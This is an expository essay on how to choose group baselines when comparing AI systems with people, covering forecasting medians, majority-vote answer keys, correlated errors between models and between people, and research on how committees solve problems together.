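In forecasting, the usual human baseline is already a group. Each forecaster gives a probability for an event, and researchers take the median, which is the middle value in sorted order. The median is closely related to majority vote because, with an odd number of forecasters, it is above 50% exactly when more than half of them put the event above 50%. The same holds for any other threshold.

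The median forecast has the same weakness as a majority vote, because it can do worse than the forecasters do on average. The Brier score, a common measure of error, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If three people forecast 90%, 60% and 30%, their average Brier score is 0.22 if the event happens and 0.42 if it doesn't. The median does better in both cases, scoring 0.16 and 0.36. But if two people forecast 90%, one forecasts 10%, and the event doesn't happen, the median scores 0.81, much worse than their average of 0.54. The mean forecast can never have a worse Brier score than the forecasters' average.

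The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench is the best-known test that compares AI with expert forecasters. Epoch AI points out that no model can have seen the answers in training, because the questions are about events that haven't happened yet. The human baseline is the median forecast of superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that this compares one model with a crowd, whose median is usually more accurate than its individual members. The reader proposed comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of superforecasters.

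AI systems have caught up even with the crowd. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the median on questions from prediction markets. On 11 August, it scored 76.6 on those questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6 (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*). A perfect score is 100, and answering 50% to every question scores about 50.

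Cassi's system gathers recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final one. The result is closer to a crowd-against-crowd comparison, so it doesn't measure how Cassi compares with a single superforecaster. The median is usually better than a typical superforecaster, and if that is true here, Cassi probably is too.

The human forecasts are also old. The 39 superforecasters made them once, in July 2024, so the institute has to compare people and AI systems on different questions and correct for differences in difficulty. The institute says this correction becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

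On market questions, both people and AI systems could see a recent market price, which itself combines the views of many traders. Dominus calculates that repeating this price would score about 71. The superforecasters scored nearly five points higher than that, and Cassi nearly six. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly worse than the price. The institute's own test models scored a median of 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. A high score on these questions may therefore depend more on the traders' judgment than on the forecaster's.

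A tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus allows both comparisons the reader suggested. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how ten professional forecasters did against 274 AI bots.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Team of ten professionals against team of the top ten bots | Professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question, not significant (p = 0.935) |
| Team of ten professionals against team of all 274 bots | Professionals ahead by 12.08 points |
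| Each professional and each bot ranked separately | Professionals in the top four places and six of the top ten |

The two teams of ten scored almost the same, yet four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Their result is more impressive because the best of 274 bots had far more chances to be lucky than the best of ten people. The team of all 274 bots also did much worse than the team of the top ten bots. Adding weak members can't lower an any-of-k score, but it can worsen a combined forecast, so a group baseline needs a rule for choosing members as well as a rule for combining their answers.

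Individual rankings elsewhere are more favourable to AI. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in Metaculus's summer cup that August. He works with a company that makes such agents, but the leaderboard is public. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. The team result in Wilson's data is consistent with AI equalling top humans, but the best professionals in that tournament were still ahead of every individual bot.

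### When the majority writes the answer key

Forecasts can be checked against what happens, but for many other tasks, such as deciding whether a comment is offensive or a speech is about security, the only answer key is people's judgments. Researchers often ask several people to label each text, treat the majority label as correct, and score individuals and AI systems against it.

Individuals have an advantage if they helped to write the answer key. Suppose three people label each text yes or no, and each is independently right with probability p. One of them disagrees with the majority only when the other two agree on the opposite label. This happens with probability p(1 − p), so each person's expected score is 1 − p(1 − p). A model that had no part in the vote lacks this advantage. The table assumes that the model's mistakes are independent of the people's.

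| True accuracy of each person | Person's score against own panel | Score of an equally accurate model | Score of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 79% | 61% | 78% |
| 80% | 84% | 74% | 90% |
| 90% | 91% | 88% | 97% |

If three people answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins and are scored against their own majority vote, each would score 75% on average, while a model that tosses a coin would score 50%. When each person is right less than about 71% of the time (exactly 1/√2), even a perfect model scores lower than the average panel member. The perfect model loses a point whenever the majority is wrong, while the people who voted for the wrong answer gain one.

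One remedy is to score each person against the majority of the other people. Kang and colleagues do this when they measure how far people agree about images, using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In the best viewing condition, a participant's kappa with the rest of the group averaged 0.63, while the highest kappa between a model and a human consensus was only about 0.4. People's mistakes resembled other people's more than any model's did, and this isn't because their own votes counted toward the majority they were scored against. Higher agreement doesn't show greater skill, since Gemini-3.8-Flash was more accurate than the consensus.

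Another remedy is to compare coders in pairs instead of using a majority vote. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per task. The three authors, all PhD students, labelled the texts without discussing them, and 13 language models and 165 online workers followed the same instructions. Twelve of the 13 models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. The exception was an older, weaker model. The online workers agreed with the students less often than the models did.

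This design scores both a person and a model against one other person's label. If everyone is right 80% of the time and mistakes are independent, two people agree on 68% of the texts, and so do a person and an equally accurate model. The model therefore no longer has the 10-point disadvantage it has under the majority key.

Agreement still doesn't prove that either side is right, because models trained on human writing may share people's misreadings. Nakamura and colleagues argue that some texts have no single right label. The models disagreed most with people, and with each other, on the texts that also divided the three students. Clearer instructions raised agreement among people and between people and models. If errors that only the models make had caused most of the disagreement, it would have been less concentrated on those texts.

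When careful readers disagree about a text, a majority-vote answer key counts a difference of opinion as a mistake. If 60% of careful readers would say yes and 40% no, the majority of a three-person panel will say no about 35% of the time, and anyone who answers yes then loses a point. Reporting how many people chose each label would distinguish texts that everyone reads the same way from texts on which only two of three people agreed.

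## Correlated errors and the effective size of a group

The formulas for any-of-k and majority vote assume that members succeed or fail independently, but the members of a real group tend to miss the same items. The eight FrontierMath teams together solved 35% of the problems. They would have solved more than twice as many if the problems had been equally hard and the teams' results independent. The more the members' failures overlap, the less a group gains from its size. This overlap differs between repeated samples of one model, several models and several people, so the gain from five attempts differs too.

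### Why members fail on the same items

People tend to get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, so a test with a wide range of difficulty produces overlapping errors even among people who have never met. Shared training adds to the overlap, since doctors who learned from the same textbooks tend to lack the same facts. Misleading cues can lead even people with different training to the same error. If a rare disease looks like a common one, for example, most doctors may diagnose the common one.

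In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) modelled how shared information makes numerical judgments agree. In their model, all experts see the same cues, such as a patient's test results, and each expert's judgment is a weighted sum of those cues plus random error. Random error weakens the correlation between two experts' judgments. The correlation is stronger when the cues correlate with each other, when there are more cues and when the experts use similar weights.

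Suppose two experts forecast sales from two uncorrelated cues with equal variance. One gives the cues weights of two-thirds and one-third, and the other reverses the weights. Without random error, their forecasts correlate at 0.8. If the cues correlate at 0.5, the forecasts correlate at 0.93. So experts can disagree about which cue matters more and still give very similar answers.

Broomell and Budescu cite correlations between experts of 0.60 for staff at *Time* magazine forecasting page sales, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and up to 0.97 in sports forecasting. The correlation that matters for a group's accuracy is the one between errors, which is usually lower because experts' judgments also correlate when they track the same true values. If the variance of the true values is four times that of the errors, the judgments of two experts with independent errors still correlate at 0.8.

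### Missing the same items and giving the same wrong answer

Two members who miss the same item can give the same wrong answer or different ones. Whether they agree can change the result of a vote but not an any-of-k score. Suppose two of five people know the answer. They win the vote if the other three give three different wrong answers, and lose it if those three agree. Any-of-five counts the item as solved in both cases.

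*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found a large gap between the two rules. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The models seldom all missed the same question, so the any-of-15 score was high, but those that answered wrong often outvoted those that answered correctly.

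Models can also all miss a question without choosing the same wrong answer. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all missed 160 of the more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, but they all chose the same wrong option on only one of them. A score that counts a question as correct if any of the 37 models gets it right would count all 160 as wrong, no matter which wrong options the models chose.

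A measure called error consistency ignores this difference. It counts how often two models are both right or both wrong, and adjusts for the agreement that their accuracy would produce by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA that counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. Both measures have the form

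(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models are right on the same 60% of a set of four-option questions and give different wrong answers to the rest. Their error consistency is 1, the maximum. If each model puts all its probability on one answer, the observed agreement for CAPA is 60% and the chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4²/3, or 41%, so CAPA is 0.32. If the models always gave the same wrong answer, both measures would be 1.

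### The effective number for averaged estimates

When a group averages its members' estimates, the effective number expresses the cost of correlation as a smaller group of independent people. For n members whose errors have an average correlation of r, it is

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

If each member's error has variance σ² and each pair of errors has correlation r, the error of the average of n members has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives an effective group size of m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r). As the group grows, m approaches 1/r, so a group of any size is equivalent to at most five independent people when the correlation is 0.2, and at most two when it is 0.5.

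The formula applies to simple averages of forecasts or other numerical estimates when the members are about equally accurate. It doesn't account for any bias that applies to every item. If everyone overestimates by 10%, so does the average, no matter how many people contribute.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested averaging on questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 models and measured errors in powers of ten. Errors in answers from the same model correlated at 0.91, which makes 30 answers worth 1.10 independent ones. Errors from different models correlated at 0.59, which would make 30 answers worth 1.65. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced the typical error by a median of only 1.7%.

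Each model's answers to a question varied independently around a typical answer, but that typical answer was usually wrong. If a model tends to say 10 million when the truth is 1 million, taking more samples brings the combined estimate closer to 10 million. The same is true of repeated guesses by one person. All 15 models shared a pattern of overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones, which explained a median of 17% of the variation in their typical errors from question to question.

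### Any-of-five and majority vote with correlated members

The effective number doesn't apply to items scored right or wrong. A common alternative is the beta-binomial model, which draws each item's solve rate from a beta distribution with parameters a and b and treats members' results on a given item as independent. The average solve rate is a/(a + b), and the correlation between two members' results is r = 1/(a + b + 1).

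For a mean solve rate of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.2, a + b is 4, so a is 1.6 and b is 2.4. The chance that all five members miss an item is

(2.4/4) × (3.4/5) × (4.4/6) × (5.4/7) × (6.4/8) = 0.185

The any-of-five score is therefore about 82%, compared with 92% for independent members. Each fraction is the chance that the next person fails when everyone before them has failed. This chance rises from 60% for the first person to 80% for the fifth, because each failure makes it more likely that the item is hard.

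The majority score adds the chances that exactly three, four or five members are right. The chance of exactly j is

C(5, j) × [a(a + 1)…(a + j − 1)] × [b(b + 1)…(b + 4 − j)]/[(a + b)(a + b + 1)…(a + b + 4)]

For j = 5, the bracket with b is left out. With a correlation of 0.2, the chances for j = 3, 4 and 5 are 18.2%, 12.3% and 5.7%, which add up to 36%.

| Correlation | Any of five, mean 40% | Majority of five, mean 40% | Majority of five, mean 60% |
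|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 32% | 68% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 36% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 39% | 61% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 60% |

Correlation always lowers the any-of-five score here, but it moves the majority score towards the individual mean, whether it starts above or below that mean. On a hard test, a group with correlated results can do better in a majority vote than an independent group, because its successes fall on the same items and form majorities there. An item counts as right in the majority score only if at least three of the five members solve it.

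Using the effective number here would understate the any-of-k score. Five members with a correlation of 0.2 have an effective number of 2.8, and 2.8 independent members would score 76%. The beta-binomial score is 82%, the same as for 3.3 independent members.

### What an average correlation leaves out

If every member misses an item, no vote or other way of choosing among their answers can get it right, so the share of such items limits the group's score. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more members, this share can't be calculated from the members' individual accuracies and pairwise correlations.

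For example, suppose three people each solve half the items, and no two people's results are correlated. At least three different patterns of results fit this description.

| Pattern | Any of three | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| All three are fully independent | 87.5% | 50% |
| All fail on a quarter of items, and exactly two succeed on the rest, with each pair equally common | 75% | 75% |
| All succeed on a quarter of items, and exactly one succeeds on the rest, with each person equally common | 100% | 25% |

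Chen measured the ceiling for 67 models on 330 problems from MATH-500, a mathematics test with open answers. Every model missed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. The size of the gap is uncertain because there are only 17 such problems, but Chen's range for the ratio of the observed to the predicted share, 1.7 to 3.4, excludes 1.

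Epoch AI's repeated runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath show a similar gap. The increase from pass@1 to pass@2 is the chance that one run fails and the next succeeds, which equals p(1 − p)(1 − r). GPT-5's pass@1 was 29% and a second run added 5.4 points, so r was about 0.74. With these values, the beta-binomial model predicts the scores for four and eight runs to within one percentage point. For 32 runs it predicts 51%, but GPT-5 scored 46%. The beta distribution assumes that every problem has some chance of success, but GPT-5 probably could not solve some of these problems in any number of runs.

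Multiple-choice questions can hide shared failures, because a large pool will usually contain a lucky guess. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions from GPQA Diamond with and without answer options. With the options, every question had at least one model that got it right. Without them, there were ten questions that no model got right.

### How alike language models are

The largest measurement of shared wrong answers is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). The paper used published results from two leaderboards of multiple-choice tests and looked at questions that both models in a pair missed.

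| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. On HuggingFace, a shared architecture (the model's basic design) added another 8 points, and models of similar size also agreed more. Agreement also depended on accuracy. According to the study's regression, two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74% of their shared errors on Helm, so using better models from different companies doesn't remove the overlap.

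The chance figures assume that all wrong options are equally tempting. But a well-written wrong option attracts both models and people, and when the answer key is wrong, all the models that choose the right answer are marked wrong for the same choice. Both problems probably account for a larger share of strong models' mistakes than of weaker models', so some of the increase with accuracy may come from the questions.

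*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a stricter baseline that accounts for each model's tendency to pick certain option letters. GPT-4.1 still shared wrong answers with three Claude models more often than expected, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. All four models missed six of the 46 questions, and the study lists flawed questions as one possible reason.

Goel and colleagues also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Their CAPA measure adjusts for accuracy, so the trend isn't simply a result of strong models agreeing on right answers.

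In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven developers. The models answered 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, and Kohli recorded each answer as right or wrong. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which gives an effective number of 2.2. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent voters with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%.

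The 2.2 describes how much the share of wrong votes varies from question to question. It doesn't mean that the panel votes exactly as well as two independent models would. Choosing models from different companies helped little, since pairs from the same company correlated at 0.44 and pairs from different companies at 0.39. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

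### Equal k, unequal opportunity

The next table lists correlations in being right or wrong from several studies. The last column shows the result of putting each correlation into the beta-binomial model, with a mean solve rate of 40% throughout.

| Who makes the attempts | Test | Correlation | Any-of-five score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, sampled repeatedly | Chen's experiment | 0.80 | 50% |
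| GPT-5, run repeatedly | FrontierMath | 0.74 | 53% |
| Six models of similar accuracy | Chen's experiment | 0.42 | 70% |
| Nine models | Kohli's three sets of sentence questions | 0.33–0.39 | 71–75% |
| People | Kohli's three sets of sentence questions | 0.08–0.17 | 83–88% |
| People, first try | ARC evaluation puzzles | 0.13 | 85% |
| Teams of four or five people | FrontierMath competition | at least 0.37 | at most 72% |

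Kohli reports effective numbers of 4.0 to 5.8 for ten human labels, and solving the formula for r gives the human range in the table. The ARC figure is the variance of the puzzles' solve rates divided by p(1 − p). The estimate for the FrontierMath teams is the lowest correlation their results allow. They gave roughly 35 correct answers to eight of the 23 problems, and the correlation is lowest if those answers were spread as evenly as possible over the eight.

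Suppose the average person and the average run of an AI model each solve 40% of a test. If the correlations in the table apply, five people would solve about 85% between them, while five samples from the AI model would solve about 50%. A report that compares any-of-five with pass@5 would therefore put people 35 points ahead despite the equal averages. Using five different AI models would close more than half of that gap. Under the beta-binomial model, a single AI model would need roughly 700 samples to match five different ones, though this number depends heavily on how many items the single AI model almost never solves.

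A company that wants to know what five runs of its model can do should still measure pass@5, because the overlap between runs limits what the model can deliver. But a low pass@5 doesn't show that AI systems in general lack the necessary knowledge, since a different model may have it.

### Whether people are always the more diverse side

The table suggests that people's failures usually overlap less than models' do, but most of its rows come from different tests. A test with a wider range of item difficulty produces a higher correlation between failures in any group. The problems in the FrontierMath competition varied widely in difficulty, and the human teams' results overlapped about as much as those of different models in other studies. Combining several people's knowledge may also make teams more alike than individuals are.

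*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that the errors of three older models correlated at 0.77 on 568 yes-or-no questions, and contrasted this with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. This popular comparison is weaker than it looks because the human range comes from earlier literature, not from the same questions. Hard-to-predict events also create correlation by themselves. If two forecasters say roughly 50% every time, their errors correlate almost perfectly, because the outcome pushes both errors in the same direction.

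Kohli compares people and models on the same questions, which is better evidence. But the answer key is the majority label of 100 people, so on questions with two options, the human solve rate can't fall below 50%. If people average 80% on such a test, this floor alone keeps their correlation at or below 0.375, while the models' correlation has no such limit. A reading that the models share but most people reject also counts as a shared error, even if it is the better one. Kohli also drew the human labels from each question's overall results without tracking who gave them, so the estimate can't reveal groups of people who tend to make the same mistakes.

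Medical cases have answer keys that don't depend on a vote among the people being tested. To compare human, AI and mixed groups, Zöller and colleagues gave five language models 2,133 cases that physicians had also diagnosed. The models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when both sides were wrong. This shows that physicians add something different to a group of models. To show that physicians are more diverse among themselves than models are, the researchers would need to report how often two physicians make the same mistake.

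Many of the same cases in that study were still hard for both physicians and models. Individual physicians listed the right diagnosis in about 51% of all cases, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases that a given model had missed. Other medical studies show a similar overlap. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, models tended to be right on the cases where physicians scored well, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.65 for two measures of model accuracy. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), all five AI systems missed the same eight of 150 primary care cases. For seven of those eight, every physician who tried the case also missed it.

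Outside medicine, the overlap between people's and models' errors varies by task. On everyday reasoning questions, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and models often slip on the same items. In 15 of 22 combinations of question type and format, one model's answers correlated with individual people's answers as strongly as people's answers did with each other. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found the opposite pattern. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved. Models struggled to count objects and read text in images, which people found easy. Across 19 categories, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64. That comparison used different questions for people and models, and its designers wrote the questions to make models fail, which may have exaggerated the contrast.

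In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied a method that chooses the answer with more votes than expected, rather than the one with the most votes. In human groups, this method can recover a right answer that most members reject. The researchers found that it does no better than majority vote for language models, and suggest that models have weaker shared biases than people, which leaves less for the method to correct. But their main analysis assumes that models answer independently once the right answer is fixed, which rules out shared misconceptions. The results from Kim and colleagues and from the Colombian law test suggest that this assumption often fails.

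How much people's errors overlap can also change with experience. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports an experiment on cancer diagnosis in which one group had AI assistance for its first 15 cases and then worked alone on the next 15. On those later cases, its members scored 18.4 on a measure of shared errors, against 31.9 for a comparison group, and their combined diagnoses lost the least accuracy to overlapping errors. Members of another group were individually more accurate than people who never had AI help, but their combined diagnoses lost slightly more accuracy to overlap.

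## Committees that work together on an answer

A committee's score depends on more than its members' separate solve rates, because a member who knows the answer may fail to convince the others. Psychologists have compared groups with individuals on the same problems since at least the 1930s, and have looked for rules that predict a group's result from its members' abilities. Two of those rules are the same as any-of-k and at-least-two, so the experiments show when a real committee reaches these baselines.

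### When one solver is enough

In 1932 the psychologist Marjorie Shaw gave three puzzles to the students of a social psychology class. In one, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals may never outnumber the missionaries. Twenty-one students worked alone, and the others formed five groups of four. The groups solved 53% of the puzzles, and the individuals solved 8%. Shaw attributed the difference to discussion within the groups.

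In *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, Lorge and Solomon (1955) proposed the simpler explanation that a group of four has four chances of including someone who can solve the puzzle. If one such member is always enough, the any-of-k formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives the group's chance of success.

| Puzzle | Individuals | Groups of four | Predicted for groups |
|---|---|---|---|
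| Jealous husbands | 3 of 21 (14%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 46% |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2 of 21 (10%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 33% |

The groups beat the prediction on all three puzzles, but on two of them the difference could easily be chance. The model failed on the missionaries puzzle because it implies that a group can't solve what no individual can, yet some groups solved this puzzle and no individual did. Five groups are too few for a firm conclusion, and their 15 results weren't independent, since two groups solved all three puzzles and two solved none.

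Lorge and Solomon then suggested that groups can combine partial solutions. In the husbands puzzle, three couples cross a river, and no wife may be with another man unless her husband is there. The first stage is realising that the boat, which holds three, should carry only one couple at a time. The second stage is mostly repetition. Suppose 15% of people can do both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second and 55% neither. A group of four fails if nobody can do the first stage (0.7⁴, or 24%) or nobody can do the second (also 24%). These cases overlap when nobody can do either (0.55⁴, or 9%), so the group fails 39% of the time and succeeds 61% of the time. The chance that it includes someone who can do both stages is only 48%.

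Lorge and Solomon chose these percentages to match the 60% that Shaw observed, so the match isn't evidence for the model. But the calculation shows that any-of-k isn't an upper limit for a committee. Any-of-k gives credit only when at least one member could solve the whole item alone, while a committee can also succeed by combining parts of the solution that different members know.

### Social decision schemes

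James Davis generalised this approach. His thesis, *Models for the Classification of Problems and the Prediction of Group Problem-Solving* (1961), used word puzzles to predict the results of 23 face-to-face groups from those of individuals. In 1973 he published a theory of social decision schemes. A scheme lists, for every possible number of members who have the right answer before the discussion, the chance that the group ends up with it. Call this chance d_r when r of the k members are right. If members are right independently with probability p, the group's chance of success is

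Σ C(k, r) p^r (1 − p)^(k − r) d_r, summed over r from 0 to k

The table shows four schemes for a group of five. The last column gives the group's score when 30% of people can solve each item.

| Scheme | d₀ | d₁ | d₂ | d₃ | d₄ | d₅ | Group's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth wins | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 83% |
| Truth-supported wins | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 47% |
| Majority wins | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16% |
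| Random member decides | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 30% |

Under "truth wins", one member with the right answer always persuades the rest, so the group gets the any-of-k score. Under "truth-supported wins", at least two members must have the right answer to persuade the rest, so the group gets the at-least-two score. A group that adopts a random member's answer scores the individual mean. The same five people can therefore score anywhere from 16% to 83% after discussion, depending on the scheme, and choosing a human baseline partly means guessing which scheme a real group would follow.

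The members don't have to be independent. A researcher can account for correlated errors by recording everyone's answer before the discussion, counting how often zero, one, two or more members were right, and using those shares instead of the ones the formula gives. If a study has published only individual scores, as with the physicians compared with MAI-DxO, the schemes can at least give a range for how a committee would have scored.

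Patrick Laughlin and colleagues tested the schemes against real groups for several decades. One correct member was usually enough for a group to answer a mathematics problem correctly, but vocabulary and general-knowledge questions usually required two. A member who knows what a rare word means often can't prove it to the others, but if a second member remembers the same meaning, the others have a good reason to believe them.

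*Collective Versus Individual Induction* reports a related result for groups of four that had to work out a hidden rule from examples. In the first experiment, the groups proposed correct rules about as often as the second-best of four people working alone. Truth-supported wins predicts this result if the four are ranked separately on each problem, because the second-best person is then right exactly when at least two of them are. In a second experiment with more time and evidence, groups did as well as the best of four people working alone. The same kind of task can therefore fit either scheme, depending on how much time and information the group has.

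### Process loss and demonstrability

In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner described a group's actual productivity as its potential productivity minus its process losses. Potential productivity is what the members could achieve if they used their abilities perfectly. Process losses arise when members try less hard or coordinate badly. In the table above, a group would score 83% under the "truth wins" rule but scores 47% under "truth-supported wins", so its process loss is 36 percentage points.

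What counts as potential depends on the task. *Kill Chaos with Kindness* (2022) summarises three of Steiner's task types:

- In a disjunctive task, such as proving a theorem, the group does as well as its best member, and any-of-k measures its potential.
- In a conjunctive task, such as an assembly line, the group does as well as its worst member, and the formula for pass^k gives its potential.
- In an additive task, such as a tug of war, the members' contributions add up.

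Most test items are disjunctive, and on these the National Academies' *Enhancing Team Performance* concludes that freely interacting groups don't exceed 1 − (1 − p)^k and generally fall well below it. The causes include social loafing, where people put less effort into pulling a rope or clapping when others share the work, and blocking, where people can't produce ideas while someone else is talking. Most of this evidence comes from strangers in a laboratory, and researchers have done little work on trained teams. An any-of-k baseline therefore usually overstates how well an untrained committee would do.

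How large the loss is depends strongly on demonstrability, the degree to which a member with the right answer can show the others that it is right. Laughlin and Ellis set out four conditions for it in 1986:

1. The group agrees on a system for judging answers, such as arithmetic.
2. It has enough information to solve the problem within that system.
3. Members who don't have the answer know enough to recognise it when someone proposes it.
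4. The member who has the answer is able and willing to explain it, and has time to do so.

*The more the merrier* (Amir, Amir and colleagues, 2018) showed that demonstrability differs from difficulty, using two classes of computer science puzzles that were about equally hard to solve. Anyone can check a proposed solution to an NP-complete puzzle fairly quickly, but checking a solution to a PSPACE-complete puzzle can be about as hard as solving it. Participants were much better at telling right solutions from wrong ones for the NP-complete puzzles. The study used nominal groups, and according to the paper, adding members can make such a group's decisions worse.

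Demonstrability does for a committee what a checker does for pass@k, except that the members do the checking themselves.

### Groups that beat their best member

Hill, who reviewed the experiments up to 1982, distinguished four standards for judging a group's performance: an individual, the most competent of several individuals, the pooled answers of people working separately, and the prediction of a mathematical model. The studies mostly supported Steiner's process losses, where groups do worse than their members' separate abilities imply, but there was some evidence of process gains, where groups do better. Many apparent contradictions in this field arise because studies use different standards, and a group that beats the average person may still do worse than the best one.

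*Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (Laughlin and colleagues, 2006) found a clear gain from working in groups. In these problems, each of ten letters stands for one of ten numbers, and solvers have to work out which is which in as few trials as possible. On each trial, they propose an expression in letters, such as A + D, and receive the answer in letters. They then guess what a letter stands for and learn whether the guess is right. People worked alone or in groups of two, three, four or five.

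Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of individuals. They also proposed more complex equations, which can reveal several letters at once. The three sizes did about equally well, and all did better than pairs. According to ScienceBlog's *Groups perform better than the best individuals at solving complex problems*, Laughlin attributed the advantage to people's ability to generate right answers together, reject wrong ones and process information effectively. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) also found that groups of three beat the best individuals of nominal groups on arithmetic puzzles with letters in place of digits.

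These problems are close to ideal for a group because everyone accepts the rules of arithmetic, each trial brings feedback, and a member who spots a contradiction can prove it in a sentence. The main measure was the number of trials rather than the share of problems solved, so the result is more like ARC-AGI-3's action counts than its solve rates. Counting trials also leaves out labour, since one trial by a group of five takes up five people's time.

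The gain is even larger on the Wason selection task, which can be scored as right or wrong. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and every card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose E and 4.

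In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), Moshman and Geil gave the task to 32 students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. Three of the individuals and 15 of the groups got it right. The next table compares the groups' solve rate with the rates that other aggregation rules would give, calculated from the individual solve rate.

| Rule | Score on the selection task |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of five, without discussion | about 1% |
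| Individual mean | 9% |
| Any of five or six people | 39–45% |
| Groups of five or six, after discussion | 75% |

An AI system that solved such tasks 60% of the time would be far ahead of people under the first three rules and behind them under the last. The any-of-k figure is approximate because it comes from only 32 people. For any-of-five to reach 75%, about a quarter of individuals would have to solve the task alone, but earlier experiments also found rates of around 10%. So some groups probably reached the answer even though none of their members would have found it alone. One member may doubt the 4 and another may notice the 7. Lorge and Solomon's staged model describes this kind of partial progress. Once someone points out what an odd number on the back of E would mean, the others can see the answer.

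### Groups that fall between the average and the best

Groups gain less when nobody can prove that an answer is the best one. *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a task in which people assign students to rooms. Each student values each room differently, and some pairs must or must not live near each other. The goal is to maximize the total value. The researchers could vary the difficulty without changing the type of task, from six students, four rooms and two constraints up to 18 students, eight rooms and 18 constraints.

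In the first phase, 1,200 people worked alone on five such tasks. In the second, 234 of them worked alone again and 588 worked in 196 groups of three, communicating by text chat. The researchers formed nominal groups of three from the people who worked alone. They compared the real groups with a random member of a nominal group and with the member who had scored highest in the first phase.

The real groups scored about 0.13 standard deviations above the random member and 0.08 below the member with the best earlier results, both statistically significant but small differences. Because the researchers chose the best member by earlier results, luck in the second phase couldn't inflate that member's score. If they had instead chosen the best of the three results afterwards, as any-of-k does, the groups would have trailed by more.

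The groups tried more solutions than individuals did, faster and over a wider range, but they didn't find better ones than the highest scorer did. About 14% of the time, they also submitted a worse solution than the best one they had found, compared with about 6% for the highest scorer. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest reducing this process loss by saving the best solution so that the group can return to it.

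Complexity mattered more for speed. At every level of complexity, groups lost time because they kept searching after finding their best solution and had to agree on when to stop. On simple tasks, this lost time outweighed the gains from working together. On the most complex tasks, groups found their best solution sooner, finished as quickly as the fastest individual and had the highest score per minute. That measure uses clock time, and three people who finish as fast as one person have used three times as much labour. The result therefore favours groups only when a deadline matters more than wages.

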